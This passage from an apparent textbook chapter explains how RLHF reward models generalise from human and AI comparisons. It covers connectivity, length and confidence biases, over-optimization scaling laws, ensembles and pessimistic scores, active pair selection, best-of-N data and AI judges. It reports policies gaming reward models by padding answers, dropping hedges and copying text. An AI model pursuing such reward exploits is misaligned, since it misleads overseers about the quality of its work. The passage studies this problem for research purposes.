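Pukdee and colleagues show that when a model gives each output of a single prompt its own score, the measure reduces to a standard measure of how well connected the comparison graph is. When the score is a weighted sum of features, the measure finds the combination of features that varies least in the training pairs relative to the test pairs. Unlike Ford's condition, it does not depend on which output won each comparison. The accompanying theorem assumes a limit on the size of scores, which rules out infinite ones.

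In that theorem, the bound on the error in the learned gaps is inversely proportional to the connectivity degree. An error can reverse the order of two outputs only if it is larger than the true gap between them, called the *margin*. If M1 is truly 2 points above M3, an error of 1.5 can't reverse their order, but it could if the true gap were 0.5. A reward model therefore needs good coverage and reasonably large margins to rank outputs correctly.

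Synthetic tests with 16 outputs per prompt supported both parts. Spreading the true scores out evenly without changing their order raised accuracy, especially with few comparisons. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing the comparisons to maximize connectivity helped when margins were large but had little effect when margins were small.

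Pukdee and colleagues then trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets. Each reward model was a weighted sum of features from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight language model. They tested all four on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general requests, and used another reward model's judgments as the correct answers.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
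|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but led to higher accuracy than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its higher connectivity. The other two datasets focus on safety, so they cover fewer of the distinctions that matter for general requests. Connectivity alone doesn't determine accuracy, since UltraFeedback did better than SHP despite its lower connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to UltraFeedback's larger margins.

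Four datasets are too few to establish that explanation. UltraFeedback had the advantage of supplying both the training and the test data, and PKU-SafeRLHF was slightly more accurate than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity and a smaller margin. The margins in the table are also learned, because the true margins are unknown. A gap of 10 means a predicted win rate of 99.995%, which is far more certainty than these accuracies justify. Gaps can easily grow this large when no comparison is repeated.

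The connectivity figures are more useful for ranking the datasets than as absolute values. If the training and test pairs have the same distribution, the degree should be 1, but UltraFeedback scored 0.0009. The measure takes the worst of a huge number of feature combinations, and in a finite sample some combination will probably have almost no variation by chance.

Making a reward model more flexible cannot increase its connectivity, because the model can then represent more pairs of functions that agree on the training data but disagree elsewhere. Developers usually train the whole network, not just a weighted sum of its features, so their comparisons leave at least as much undetermined as the figures for the simpler model suggest.

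## How a reward model scores outputs nobody has compared

A reward model scores outputs by their features, so it applies what it learns from the compared outputs to all the others, including M3, the dangerous dose answer. This *generalization* substitutes for the judgments that nobody made. It works if the features the model learned to reward are the ones people care about, but the comparisons often don't contain enough information to identify those features.

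### Accuracy or length?

Suppose a reward model has only two features and computes the score as w₁ · accuracy + w₂ · length. In every comparison, the preferred output is one unit more accurate and one unit longer, where a unit of length is 100 words. The predicted gap is then always w₁ + w₂. If the preferred output wins 88% of the time, the best-fitting gap is 2, but any division of those 2 points fits equally well:

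| Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Predicted win rate in the data | Points gained by adding 300 words of padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 6 |

A million more comparisons of the same kind would leave the table unchanged, because none of them would vary length alone. The policy, however, can change length without changing accuracy. With β = 1, the exact solution from the first section multiplies the odds of the padded answer over the plain one by about 20 under the second reward model and about 400 under the third.

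The data don't determine how the 2 points are divided between accuracy and length, so the division depends on the training method. A slight penalty on large weights favors the smallest w₁² + w₂², which here means an even split. If the network represents length on a scale three times as large, as it might for a feature that is easy to read off the text, the smallest weights give length 1.8 of the 2 points and accuracy 0.2. Counting words is much easier than checking a dose of ibuprofen, so length may well start with this advantage.

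Real data are less extreme, because annotators sometimes prefer a short accurate answer to a long inaccurate one. The predicted gap for such a pair is w₁ − w₂, so these comparisons separate the two weights, and they do so better when the dataset has more of them.

### Length bias in real reward models

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's benefit came from output length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets, grouped outputs of similar length, and checked how much the reward rose within each group.

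| Dataset | Average length before RLHF | Average length after | Share of the reward gain not explained by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (answers to questions, human choices) | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 2% |
| Stack Exchange (technical answers, upvotes) | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 53% |
| RLCD (dialogue, machine-made preferences) | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 27% |

The Stack Exchange outputs were already close to the maximum length, so the policy had little room to gain by writing more.

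Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded outputs only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. On RLCD, it won 64%, against 63%. Language models simulated the annotators in these evaluations and may favor long answers. That preference can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight samples did worse on both datasets, even though those samples were longer than the length-trained policy's outputs.

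Annotators favored longer outputs only slightly, but the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When the researchers rebalanced the training data so that longer outputs no longer had an advantage, the correlation disappeared, but accuracy on new comparisons fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. That reward model had apparently learned little besides length. On RLCD, rebalancing barely reduced the correlation, from 0.67 to 0.62.

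Later models still have this problem. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 for a standard Bradley–Terry reward model and 0.47 for its own corrected version, the lowest of the methods it tested. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average answer length of the language model Qwen3-8B from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A modified method raised the same model's score on a chat benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers of 1,178 tokens, so better answers did not require the extra length.

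Developers who correct a reward model's preference for long answers can also overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five reward models preferred a correct solution to a school math problem over an incorrect one, and varied the length of the correct solution. An older model did no better than chance when the correct solution was concise, but usually chose it when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, favored concise solutions instead and sometimes chose a concise incorrect one over a long correct one.

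All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure", and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with that hedge. This bias would favor M3, whose prose is clear and confident.

Such biases are hard to remove one at a time. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a length penalty subtracted from the reward. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. When the model was trained without the penalty, neither changed. Hedges add length, and reward models tend to score confident text higher, so dropping hedges reduced the penalty and also tended to raise the reward model's score.

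### Training moves the policy away from the compared outputs

A wrong weight on length does limited harm as long as new outputs resemble the compared ones. Suppose annotators compared answers of 100 to 300 words, and the longer ones were better. A reward model that scores answers only by length would rank these well. Reinforcement learning then raises the score by lengthening answers to 600 words, where more length no longer helps and annotators have compared no answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use this example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and mention seeing the behavior in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup.

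Random errors in the scores would also make true rewards fall short of scores, since optimizing a policy for high scores partly selects outputs whose scores are too high by chance. If the errors and the true rewards are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, only half of any gain in score is a gain in true reward. The true reward would still keep rising, so these errors alone can't explain a fall, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to outputs outside the range of the training data.

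Measuring the fall with human annotators would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. This "gold" model labeled pairs of outputs, smaller reward models trained on up to 90,000 of those labels, and the gold model then judged what happened as a policy pursued the smaller models' scores. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The gold reward followed these curves:

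- choosing the best of n samples: d · (a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The constant a measures how useful the reward model is at first, and b measures how quickly that usefulness declines as optimization increases. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak comes at the best of about 150 samples. At the best of 60,000, a third of the peak gain has been lost, though the smaller model's score is still rising. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

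More comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. The gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the experiment deliberately leaves out the errors annotators make when they prefer an output that only looks good.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it over-optimizes too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits the win rates of methods like DPO. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

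A newer measurement concerns the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly like

√( min( log m, K ) )

where m is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Returns to data are therefore very slow. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log m), 500 times as many comparisons would increase it by about 40%. The formula also implies that a developer should let the policy move further only in proportion to log m.

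The curve explains 95% to 99% of the variation across settings, although plain log m fits about equally well for the smallest reward model. The theory behind the curve is harder to believe, because it gives every output an independent true reward. A comparison would then give information only about the outputs in it, and the best estimate for an output nobody compared would be the average reward. In the experiment, the reward models scored only outputs and prompts that weren't in their training data. They did much better than predicting the average would, so they must have generalized in a way that the theory leaves out. The tests also used no human labels, and they selected and reweighted samples instead of training a policy.

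### Collecting comparisons of the new outputs

The most direct remedy is to have annotators compare the current policy's outputs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* tested this in 2019 by training two policies. The first used a reward model trained only on comparisons of the original model's outputs. For the second, annotators kept comparing outputs as the policy changed, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times.

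With 60,000 labels in each case, fresh comparisons improved summaries. The paper's introduction reports that annotators preferred the fresh-data policy 71% of the time on Reddit posts, but its results table gives 64% for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles. With 5,000 labels, fresh comparisons brought no gain in continuing a story in a given style. The two policies split the wins evenly for positive tone and 52 to 48 for vivid description. The researchers suggest that style needs very little data because the language model can already recognize sentiment. A reward model that starts with the right feature is less likely to misjudge new outputs.

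The summary result is only suggestive. In the same table, a policy trained on 30,000 Reddit labels beat one trained on 60,000 in 60% of cases, so chance differences between training runs could account for much of a 64% win rate.

Gao and colleagues estimated the gain from collecting comparisons repeatedly. If a developer splits the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, their curve predicts an extra gain of b · d · log k, or about 1.4 · b · d for four rounds. The estimate depends on two untested assumptions, that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add up to d.

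Fresh comparisons correct the reward model's mistakes about new outputs, but they also train it on the annotators' mistakes. The summarization policy trained with fresh comparisons was the one that copied whole sentences, and according to the paper, collecting labels continuously made it harder to catch labelers who rewarded copying. The researchers recommended collecting data in batches instead, as developers now generally do.

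### Caution where the data are thin

A developer who can't collect new comparisons can try to keep the policy away from outputs whose scores are unreliable. The KL penalty does this crudely, since it holds the policy near its starting point in every direction. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early, in that the gold reward at a given distance from the start was the same with or without it. They warn that this could depend on their training settings. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, outputs on all three datasets were still longer than the starting model's.

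An *ensemble* of reward models is more selective. In the table above, the model in the first row gives all the credit to accuracy, and the model in the last row gives it all to length. Suppose both give an answer the same score, and padding it with 300 words raises their scores by 0 and 6. The average rises by 3, so a policy trained on the average would still pad. The lower of the two scores doesn't rise. The average minus half the variance falls by 1.5, so padding lowers the reward under that rule.

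Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three rules with five reward models, in a setup like Gao's. They also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. When choosing the best of up to 12,500 samples, both cautious rules eliminated over-optimization, but averaging did not when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

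The five models were trained on the same data and differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer and the order of the examples. These differences are enough to expose errors that arise by chance, but not an error that the data or the underlying language model causes in every copy. If length accounts for 1.8 of the 2 points in all five models, all five will give padded answers high scores. *Helping or Herding?* reports that reward model ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

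Zhu and colleagues instead calculate how uncertain each score is and subtract a penalty for it. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the pessimistic score is

w · φ − c · √( φᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ φ )

The features φ are now measured relative to some reference output, and Σ measures how much each combination of features varied in the comparisons. I is the identity matrix, λ is a small constant, and c sets the degree of caution. The penalty is large when an output differs from the reference in a combination of features that never varied in the comparisons.

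In the two-feature example, accuracy and length always rose together. With λ = 0.01, the penalty for an output that is three units longer and no more accurate is about seven times the penalty for one that is three units longer and three units more accurate. The first penalty is larger because length and accuracy never varied separately in the data, not because the method identifies length as the wrong feature. An output that was three units more accurate and no longer would get the same penalty as the first.

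Zhu and colleagues prove that this caution can be necessary. They construct a case with four possible outputs in which a policy that always picks the highest fitted score falls short of the best output by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. This happens because rarely compared outputs can get high scores by winning by chance. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

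Their guarantee is useful only if the comparisons include outputs like the best ones, because pessimism steers the policy away from any answer unlike those the annotators saw, even the best. The calculation also assumes fixed features, and Zhu and colleagues note that it may not apply directly to a neural network. They see the KL penalty as a practical substitute.

### Does accuracy on held-out comparisons predict a good policy?

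Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on *held-out* comparisons, which they kept out of training. In the two-feature example, all three reward models would have the same accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source. A reward model can therefore do well on this test even if it scores outputs only by length.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy can mislead in another way. Reinforcement learning depends on differences between the scores of outputs the policy is likely to produce. Suppose a reward model scores M1, M2 and M3 at 0.02, 0.01 and 0, and gibberish at −10. Its ranking is perfect, but a policy that never writes gibberish gets almost no signal from it. Razin and colleagues measure this signal by the *reward variance*, which is the variance of the scores over the policy's own outputs. They prove that training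 is slow when the reward variance is low.

In their experiments, another reward model served as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons between the policy's own outputs and comparisons between other models' outputs from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth by moving the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs | Reward variance |
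|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Half and half | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback outputs | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which was built to demonstrate the effect, so the negative correlation in particular shouldn't be taken as a general rule. Razin and colleagues also found that with longer training, policies trained on the imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner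 and could get worse. For choosing the best of n samples, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, because only the order of the rewards matters.

The first and third rows matter more for ordinary practice. A benchmark made of other models' outputs would rank the third reward model far above the first, although the first is more accurate on the outputs it will score. Razin and colleagues report that reward models like the third, accurate on other models' outputs but not on the policy's, trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimization. In another test with four public reward models, the one that produced the best policy depended on the language model being trained.

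The public benchmarks RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench have the same weakness, because they score reward models on a fixed collection of outputs. Lamparth and colleagues cite one study in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score trained the weakest policy. The reward model in their own length-penalty experiment topped the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when Fein and colleagues tested it.

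A reward model can also score well on some of the test pairs by relying on the biases described above, without judging what the pairs are meant to test. *UNMASK* (2026) automatically searched RewardBench 2 for such shortcuts. In the part of the benchmark about staying on topic, nine of the ten features that best separated good outputs from bad ones were about length and formatting, not wording. In the safety part, an output that refused apologetically was almost certain to be the preferred one.

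Better test pairs would help, but Lamparth and colleagues prove that no fixed set of them is enough to confirm that a correction for bias has worked. They keep the test outputs, the reward model, the correction and the true reward the same, and change only the policy that training starts from. The correction succeeds for one starting policy, shifts the bias to a different feature for another, and lowers the true reward for a third. Every score computed on the test outputs is the same in all three cases, even scores that use each output's true reward.

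They recommend using the reward model to train at least two different language models or select from their outputs, then measuring length, confidence and flattery in the results as well as correctness. This takes more resources than running a benchmark, and it can detect changes only in the features measured. They found that none of 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved elsewhere.

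## Which pairs to compare, and when an AI makes the comparison

A developer whose reward model misjudges new outputs can pay for more comparisons, but many would waste money. Asking people whether they prefer the correct dose answer M1 to a page of gibberish would change nothing, because any reasonable reward model already predicts the answer. A comparison is *informative* if its possible answers would lead to noticeably different scores for outputs that matter. *Active selection* uses the current model to look for such comparisons instead of picking pairs at random.

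### Three reasons to choose a pair

One reason to ask people about a pair is that the reward model's prediction is uncertain. A prediction of 50% can be either well established or uncertain. If 10,000 people have compared poems P1 and P2 and split evenly, the prediction should be 50%, and another answer would add almost nothing. If nobody has compared M2 with M3, the prediction may also be 50%, but a few answers could move it to 95%.

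A developer may also choose a pair because the answer would correct many other scores. In the previous section's example, comparing a short accurate answer with a long inaccurate one would help to separate the credit for accuracy from the credit for length, which would correct scores on thousands of prompts. *D-optimal design*, a classical statistical method, formalizes this choice. Each comparison contributes a matrix built from the difference between its two outputs' features, and the method picks the comparison that most increases the determinant of the sum of these matrices. Suppose the first comparison has the difference (1, 1), meaning that one output is one unit more accurate and one unit longer. A second comparison with the same difference leaves the determinant at 0, while one with the difference (1, −1) raises it to 4.

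The policy's behavior also matters when choosing pairs, because an uncertain score does little harm if the policy will never produce the output. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes the key challenge as finding the large uncertainties that are most relevant to improving the policy. A common shortcut is to sample outputs from the current policy, which also keeps the comparisons up to date as the policy changes.

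### Asking where predictions disagree

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, look for uncertain predictions among outputs that the policy actually produces. Their reward model has one large shared network and 100 small *heads*, each of which turns the network's representation of an output into its own score. The heads start from different random weights, and each includes a random part that training never changes, so they tend to disagree where the data leave room for it. For each prompt, the procedure is:

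1. Sample 16 outputs from the current policy, which make 120 pairs.
2. For each pair, put each head's two scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. This gives 100 predictions of how likely people are to prefer the first output.
3. Calculate the variance of the 100 predictions.
4. Ask for a judgment on the pair with the largest variance.

In symbols, the rule picks the outputs y and y′ that maximize

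Var_z [ σ( r_z(x, y) − r_z(x, y′) ) ]

where r_z is the score from head z. If every head predicts 50% for P1 against P2, the variance is zero and the rule passes over the pair. If half the heads give M2 a 90% chance against M3 and the other half give it 10%, the variance is 0.16. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The rule prefers to ask about "positive" and "Neutral" rather than "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", which mean the same thing.

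Like the ensembles in the previous section, the heads can all make the same mistake. Their predictions then agree, so the rule won't select the comparison that would correct them.

With a Gemma model of 9 billion parameters, the method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. Selecting which outputs to compare accounts for only part of this tenfold reduction. Ordinary RLHF used comparisons of only the starting model's outputs, while the new method updated the policy after every 64 choices and adjusted the training signal to keep performance from collapsing. A variant that updated just as often but used two randomly chosen outputs out of the sixteen for each comparison also did much better than ordinary RLHF.

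A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated all the human choices and also judged the final policies. The paper also projects a 1,000-fold saving at a million choices, where the ordinary version would need a billion, but this projection extends fitted curves far beyond the data.

### Gains over random choice

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object to selecting by uncertainty alone. Suppose the estimated gap between two outputs is 3, give or take 2. The uncertainty is large, but the gap is at least 1, so the order is already clear. For another pair the estimate is 0.2, give or take 0.5, and either output could be better. Their rule picks the pair with the largest value of

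margin of error − |estimated gap|

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second. They construct a case with d unrelated comparisons in which all the gaps are 1 except for one small gap, ε. Selecting by uncertainty takes on the order of d/ε² labels, and their rule takes d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

On Anthropic's public data about helpfulness and harmlessness, the rule led to more accurate predictions of people's held-out choices than random selection and four other rules. When the reward models chose the best of eight new outputs, the rule still did better on average, but only slightly better than D-optimal design, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. One drawback is that the rule uses labels on close pairs, where people are least consistent and a wrong order does the least harm.

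In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had more success with the opposite approach. They generated outputs for each prompt with 30 language models, used various rules to choose two, and had an AI judge label the pair. They then used each resulting dataset to fine-tune a language model with DPO and to train a separate reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model, in points.

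| Rule for choosing the pair | Average gain of the fine-tuned model on four benchmarks | Gain of the reward model on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain prediction | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two outputs that both look best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A large model's output and a small model's, with the large model's always the winner | 13.7 | 10.0 |

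In fine-tuning, rules that select pairs with a large gap between the two answers did better with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons than random selection did with 60,000. Melikidze and colleagues think these pairs give a clearer training signal than pairs of two strong answers. Nearly all of the advantage came from two of the four benchmarks, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2, and the rules were no better than random selection on instruction following. For training reward models, random selection was much more competitive, perhaps because it produces more varied data.

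The method in the last row needs no judgments, and it gave the best fine-tuned model but by far the worst reward model. As explained earlier, scores learned from such data mainly measure how typical an output is of the stronger model.

Active selection has not always beaten random choice. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) found prompts on which the model's outputs were unpredictable, then picked pairs with a large predicted gap. They reported average win-rate gains of 1% to 6% with models of about a billion parameters. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) retested this approach on newer models with up to 7 billion parameters, training them on comparisons of their own current outputs. They found no consistent gain in win rate over random choice, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as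 long.

Active selection did help Gemma-2B, whose training was unstable. With random pairs and one of the judges, the model's accuracy on general benchmarks fell by almost 10 points on average because some runs collapsed. With active selection, its accuracy hardly changed.

Oh's method and the most successful rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback* both favor large predicted gaps, so their results may differ because they selected from different sets of outputs. Thirty models of very different quality produce both good and bad pairs to choose from, whereas several samples from one policy may be too similar for the choice to matter. The quality of the uncertainty estimate also matters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared active with random selection under five ways of estimating uncertainty. Active selection did better with three, made no difference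 with the paper's own method, and failed with the fifth.

### Pairing the best of N with another output

Many datasets use a simpler form of selection. The developer samples N outputs for a prompt, an annotator or AI judge picks the best, and the dataset pairs it with either the worst output or a random one of the others. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows how the choice of N affects what a reward model learns.

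Let F(y) be the probability that a random output is no better than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it is strictly worse. The chance that y is the best of N is then

F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

The main analysis draws the rejected output separately to keep the mathematics simple. If the rejected output is random, the learned score of y is the logarithm of a ratio, plus a constant for the prompt. The ratio is the chance that y is the chosen output divided by the ordinary probability of y. These scores put the outputs in the right order. The scores learned from the usual best-of-N data approach them as N grows, provided the reward model's scores are bounded.

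Suppose a model produces four outputs, A to D from best to worst, with equal probability, and we keep the best of N samples. With N = 2, we keep A 44% of the time and B 31%, so the gap between their scores (log probabilities) is 0.34. With N = 8, the chances are 90% and 10%, and the gap is 2.2. The larger gap makes the order easier to learn.

But a larger N also concentrates the comparisons on fewer pairs:

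| N | Best of N against a random output: pairs that include A | Same data: B against C | Best of N against the worst of N: A against D | Same data: B against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 17% | 24% | 16% |
| 8 | 93% | 3% | 81% | 1% |

As N grows, the comparison graph approaches a star with A at the center, or a single line between A and D if the rejected output is the worst. In both cases, outputs in the middle of the range are almost never compared with each other, and the connectivity degree falls.

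On synthetic data, large values of N worked best when there were few comparisons. With 8,192 or more comparisons, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values, and with 131,072 it beat N = 8 by up to 10 points. On real prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, a reward model trained on 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 with N = 2. N = 2 needed half as many generated outputs to reach that accuracy, but it was never more accurate than N = 16.

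Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce, and a small N when labels are plentiful and generating outputs is the main constraint. They also advise developers to generate many outputs that fall in quality between those the reward model must tell apart, because this widens the gap between the learned rewards. For safety, these are mediocre answers between harmful and acceptable ones. Adding more low-scoring outputs improved accuracy on a safety dataset, while adding more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially.

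The advice about scarce labels depends on how annotators find the best output. Finding it by pairwise comparison takes N − 1 comparisons, or fifteen for N = 16, because every output except the winner has to lose once. The paper gives a maximum of log₂ N, or four, which is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. The 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 would take 30,720 pairwise judgments, far more than the 8,192 they are supposed to replace. The method saves work only if people can pick the best of sixteen at a glance, which may be possible with pictures but not with long texts.

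### Do AI judges end the scarcity?

A language model can compare two outputs at low cost, so a developer can afford far more comparisons than with human annotators. Comparing every pair still gets expensive quickly as the number of outputs grows. Sixteen outputs make 120 pairs and 64 make 2,016, so comparing every pair among 64 outputs for each of 33,000 prompts would require about 67 million comparisons. Rating each output separately takes only one rating per output, but it has the problems with ratings described earlier.

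An AI judge can also assess new outputs while the policy is training. It then serves the same function as a reward model, since it assesses texts that no person has compared. The comparison graph may be dense, but its edges record the judge's preferences, and there is still just as little evidence that people share them.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a dataset of 40 million comparisons, 26 million of them curated, that combines human and AI judgments. People first checked a small set of comparisons using search engines and language models. The developers then trained a reward model and tested it on the human-checked data. For each mistake the model made, they retrieved up to eight similar comparisons from a large pool and had AI judges label them, with examples of human judgments in the prompt. They repeated this process eight times and collected about a million comparisons. AI systems then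 filtered and relabeled tens of millions more without human help.

Adding 12 million uncurated comparisons did not improve on the first reward model. In a test of a single round, filtering by AI judges raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar human-labeled examples added a further 0.9 points to their result. In a separate test, human annotators raised the score by 3.2 points when they had guidelines and tools, but by only 0.4 when they saw just the conversation and the two outputs. These AI judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

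### How often AI judges and people agree

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that early work by Zheng found strong AI judges agreed with people on general chat more than 80% of the time. *MindTailor* (2026) reports that, in the same research, people agreed with one another about 81% of the time when neither called a tie and 63% of the time when ties were included.

Agreement can be lower on specialized work. In *DSArena* (2026), which compares AI agents on data analysis, three recent AI judges agreed with human votes on 66% to 67% of 500 comparisons. The judges put more weight on how many tools an agent used and how many files it produced, while people favored fast results and visually rich reports. These differences were large enough to change the agents' ranking.

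Some disagreement arises when one judge calls a tie and another has a preference. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people and two AI judges compare research ideas. The AI judges agreed with each other 82% of the time and with people about 64% of the time, while people agreed with one another only 44% of the time. Opposite preferences were rare in all three cases, at 10% or less. Because the AI judges agreed with each other so often, adding a second one may do little to correct a preference they share.

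An AI judge can seem to agree with people more often than they agree with each other. For persuasive arguments, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) found that an AI judge matched the human majority 72% of the time, while two people agreed only 56% of the time. Part of this gap arises because the judge was compared with a majority vote, which removes much of the noise in individual answers (*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, 2026). If each person chooses the more popular argument 67% of the time, two people agree 56% of the time, but each agrees with the majority of a large panel 67% of the time. This effect could therefore account for up to 11 of the 16 points. *STATe-of-Thoughts* also ran a fairer test, replacing one person at a time with the AI judge. In 84% of cases, the judge agreed with the remaining people at least as often as the person it replaced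 did. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that pooling labels from raters who disagree often makes AI judges appear to match or surpass people.

An AI judge with a high agreement rate can still bias the reward model if its errors all lean in the same direction. For example, if the judge favors long answers, the reward model will learn that preference more precisely with every label.

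Chatbot users could supply many human comparisons, but some of them click carelessly. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user outputs from a stronger and a weaker model. If attentive users choose the stronger model 70% of the time, someone who chooses it only half the time is probably clicking at random, and the developer can drop that person's answers. This may also remove attentive people who like the weaker model's style.

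### Writing the criteria down

A developer can write down what people want instead of inferring it from their choices. A *principle* is a general instruction, such as "prefer concise answers without jargon", and a *rubric* is a list of specific criteria an output should meet. An AI judge then scores outputs against the principle or rubric.

*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary comparisons record which output won but not why, which can allow length bias. Its model takes a principle, a prompt and a list of outputs, and returns its reasoning, a score for each output and a ranking. A developer can change the principle without collecting new comparisons, and scoring a whole list at once avoids comparing every pair.

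Yu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs, to test whether reward models follow principles. Four AI judges proposed the rankings, and an algorithm kept orderings that most of the judges supported. Two people then checked each result, and the researchers kept only those both accepted. People may accept a plausible ranking they would not have produced themselves, so a high score on the benchmark partly reflects agreement with the four AI judges.

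Specific criteria can make judgments more consistent. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and an AI judge decided whether chatbot outputs violated particular rules. The judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with one another (88.9%). *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reported less encouraging results for research plans. AI judges agreed with experts 89% to 98% of the time when the experts said a plan failed a rubric item, but only 22% to 49% of the time when the experts said it satisfied the item. A policy trained on the judges' verdicts would therefore get no credit for much of what experts accept.

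A rubric's scores also depend on what its writer includes. Suppose the rubric for the ibuprofen question gives one point each for stating a daily limit, stating the correct limit and saying who should ask a doctor first. M1 gets three points and the evasive M2 gets none, but the dangerous M3 gets one for stating a limit. Adding a point for safe advice only brings M2 level with M3, so the writer must also give safety more weight to rank M2 higher. A rubric for the birthday poem could give points for rhyme and for mentioning the grandmother's age, but as with the goldfish poem, readers would struggle to write down the rest of what they like.

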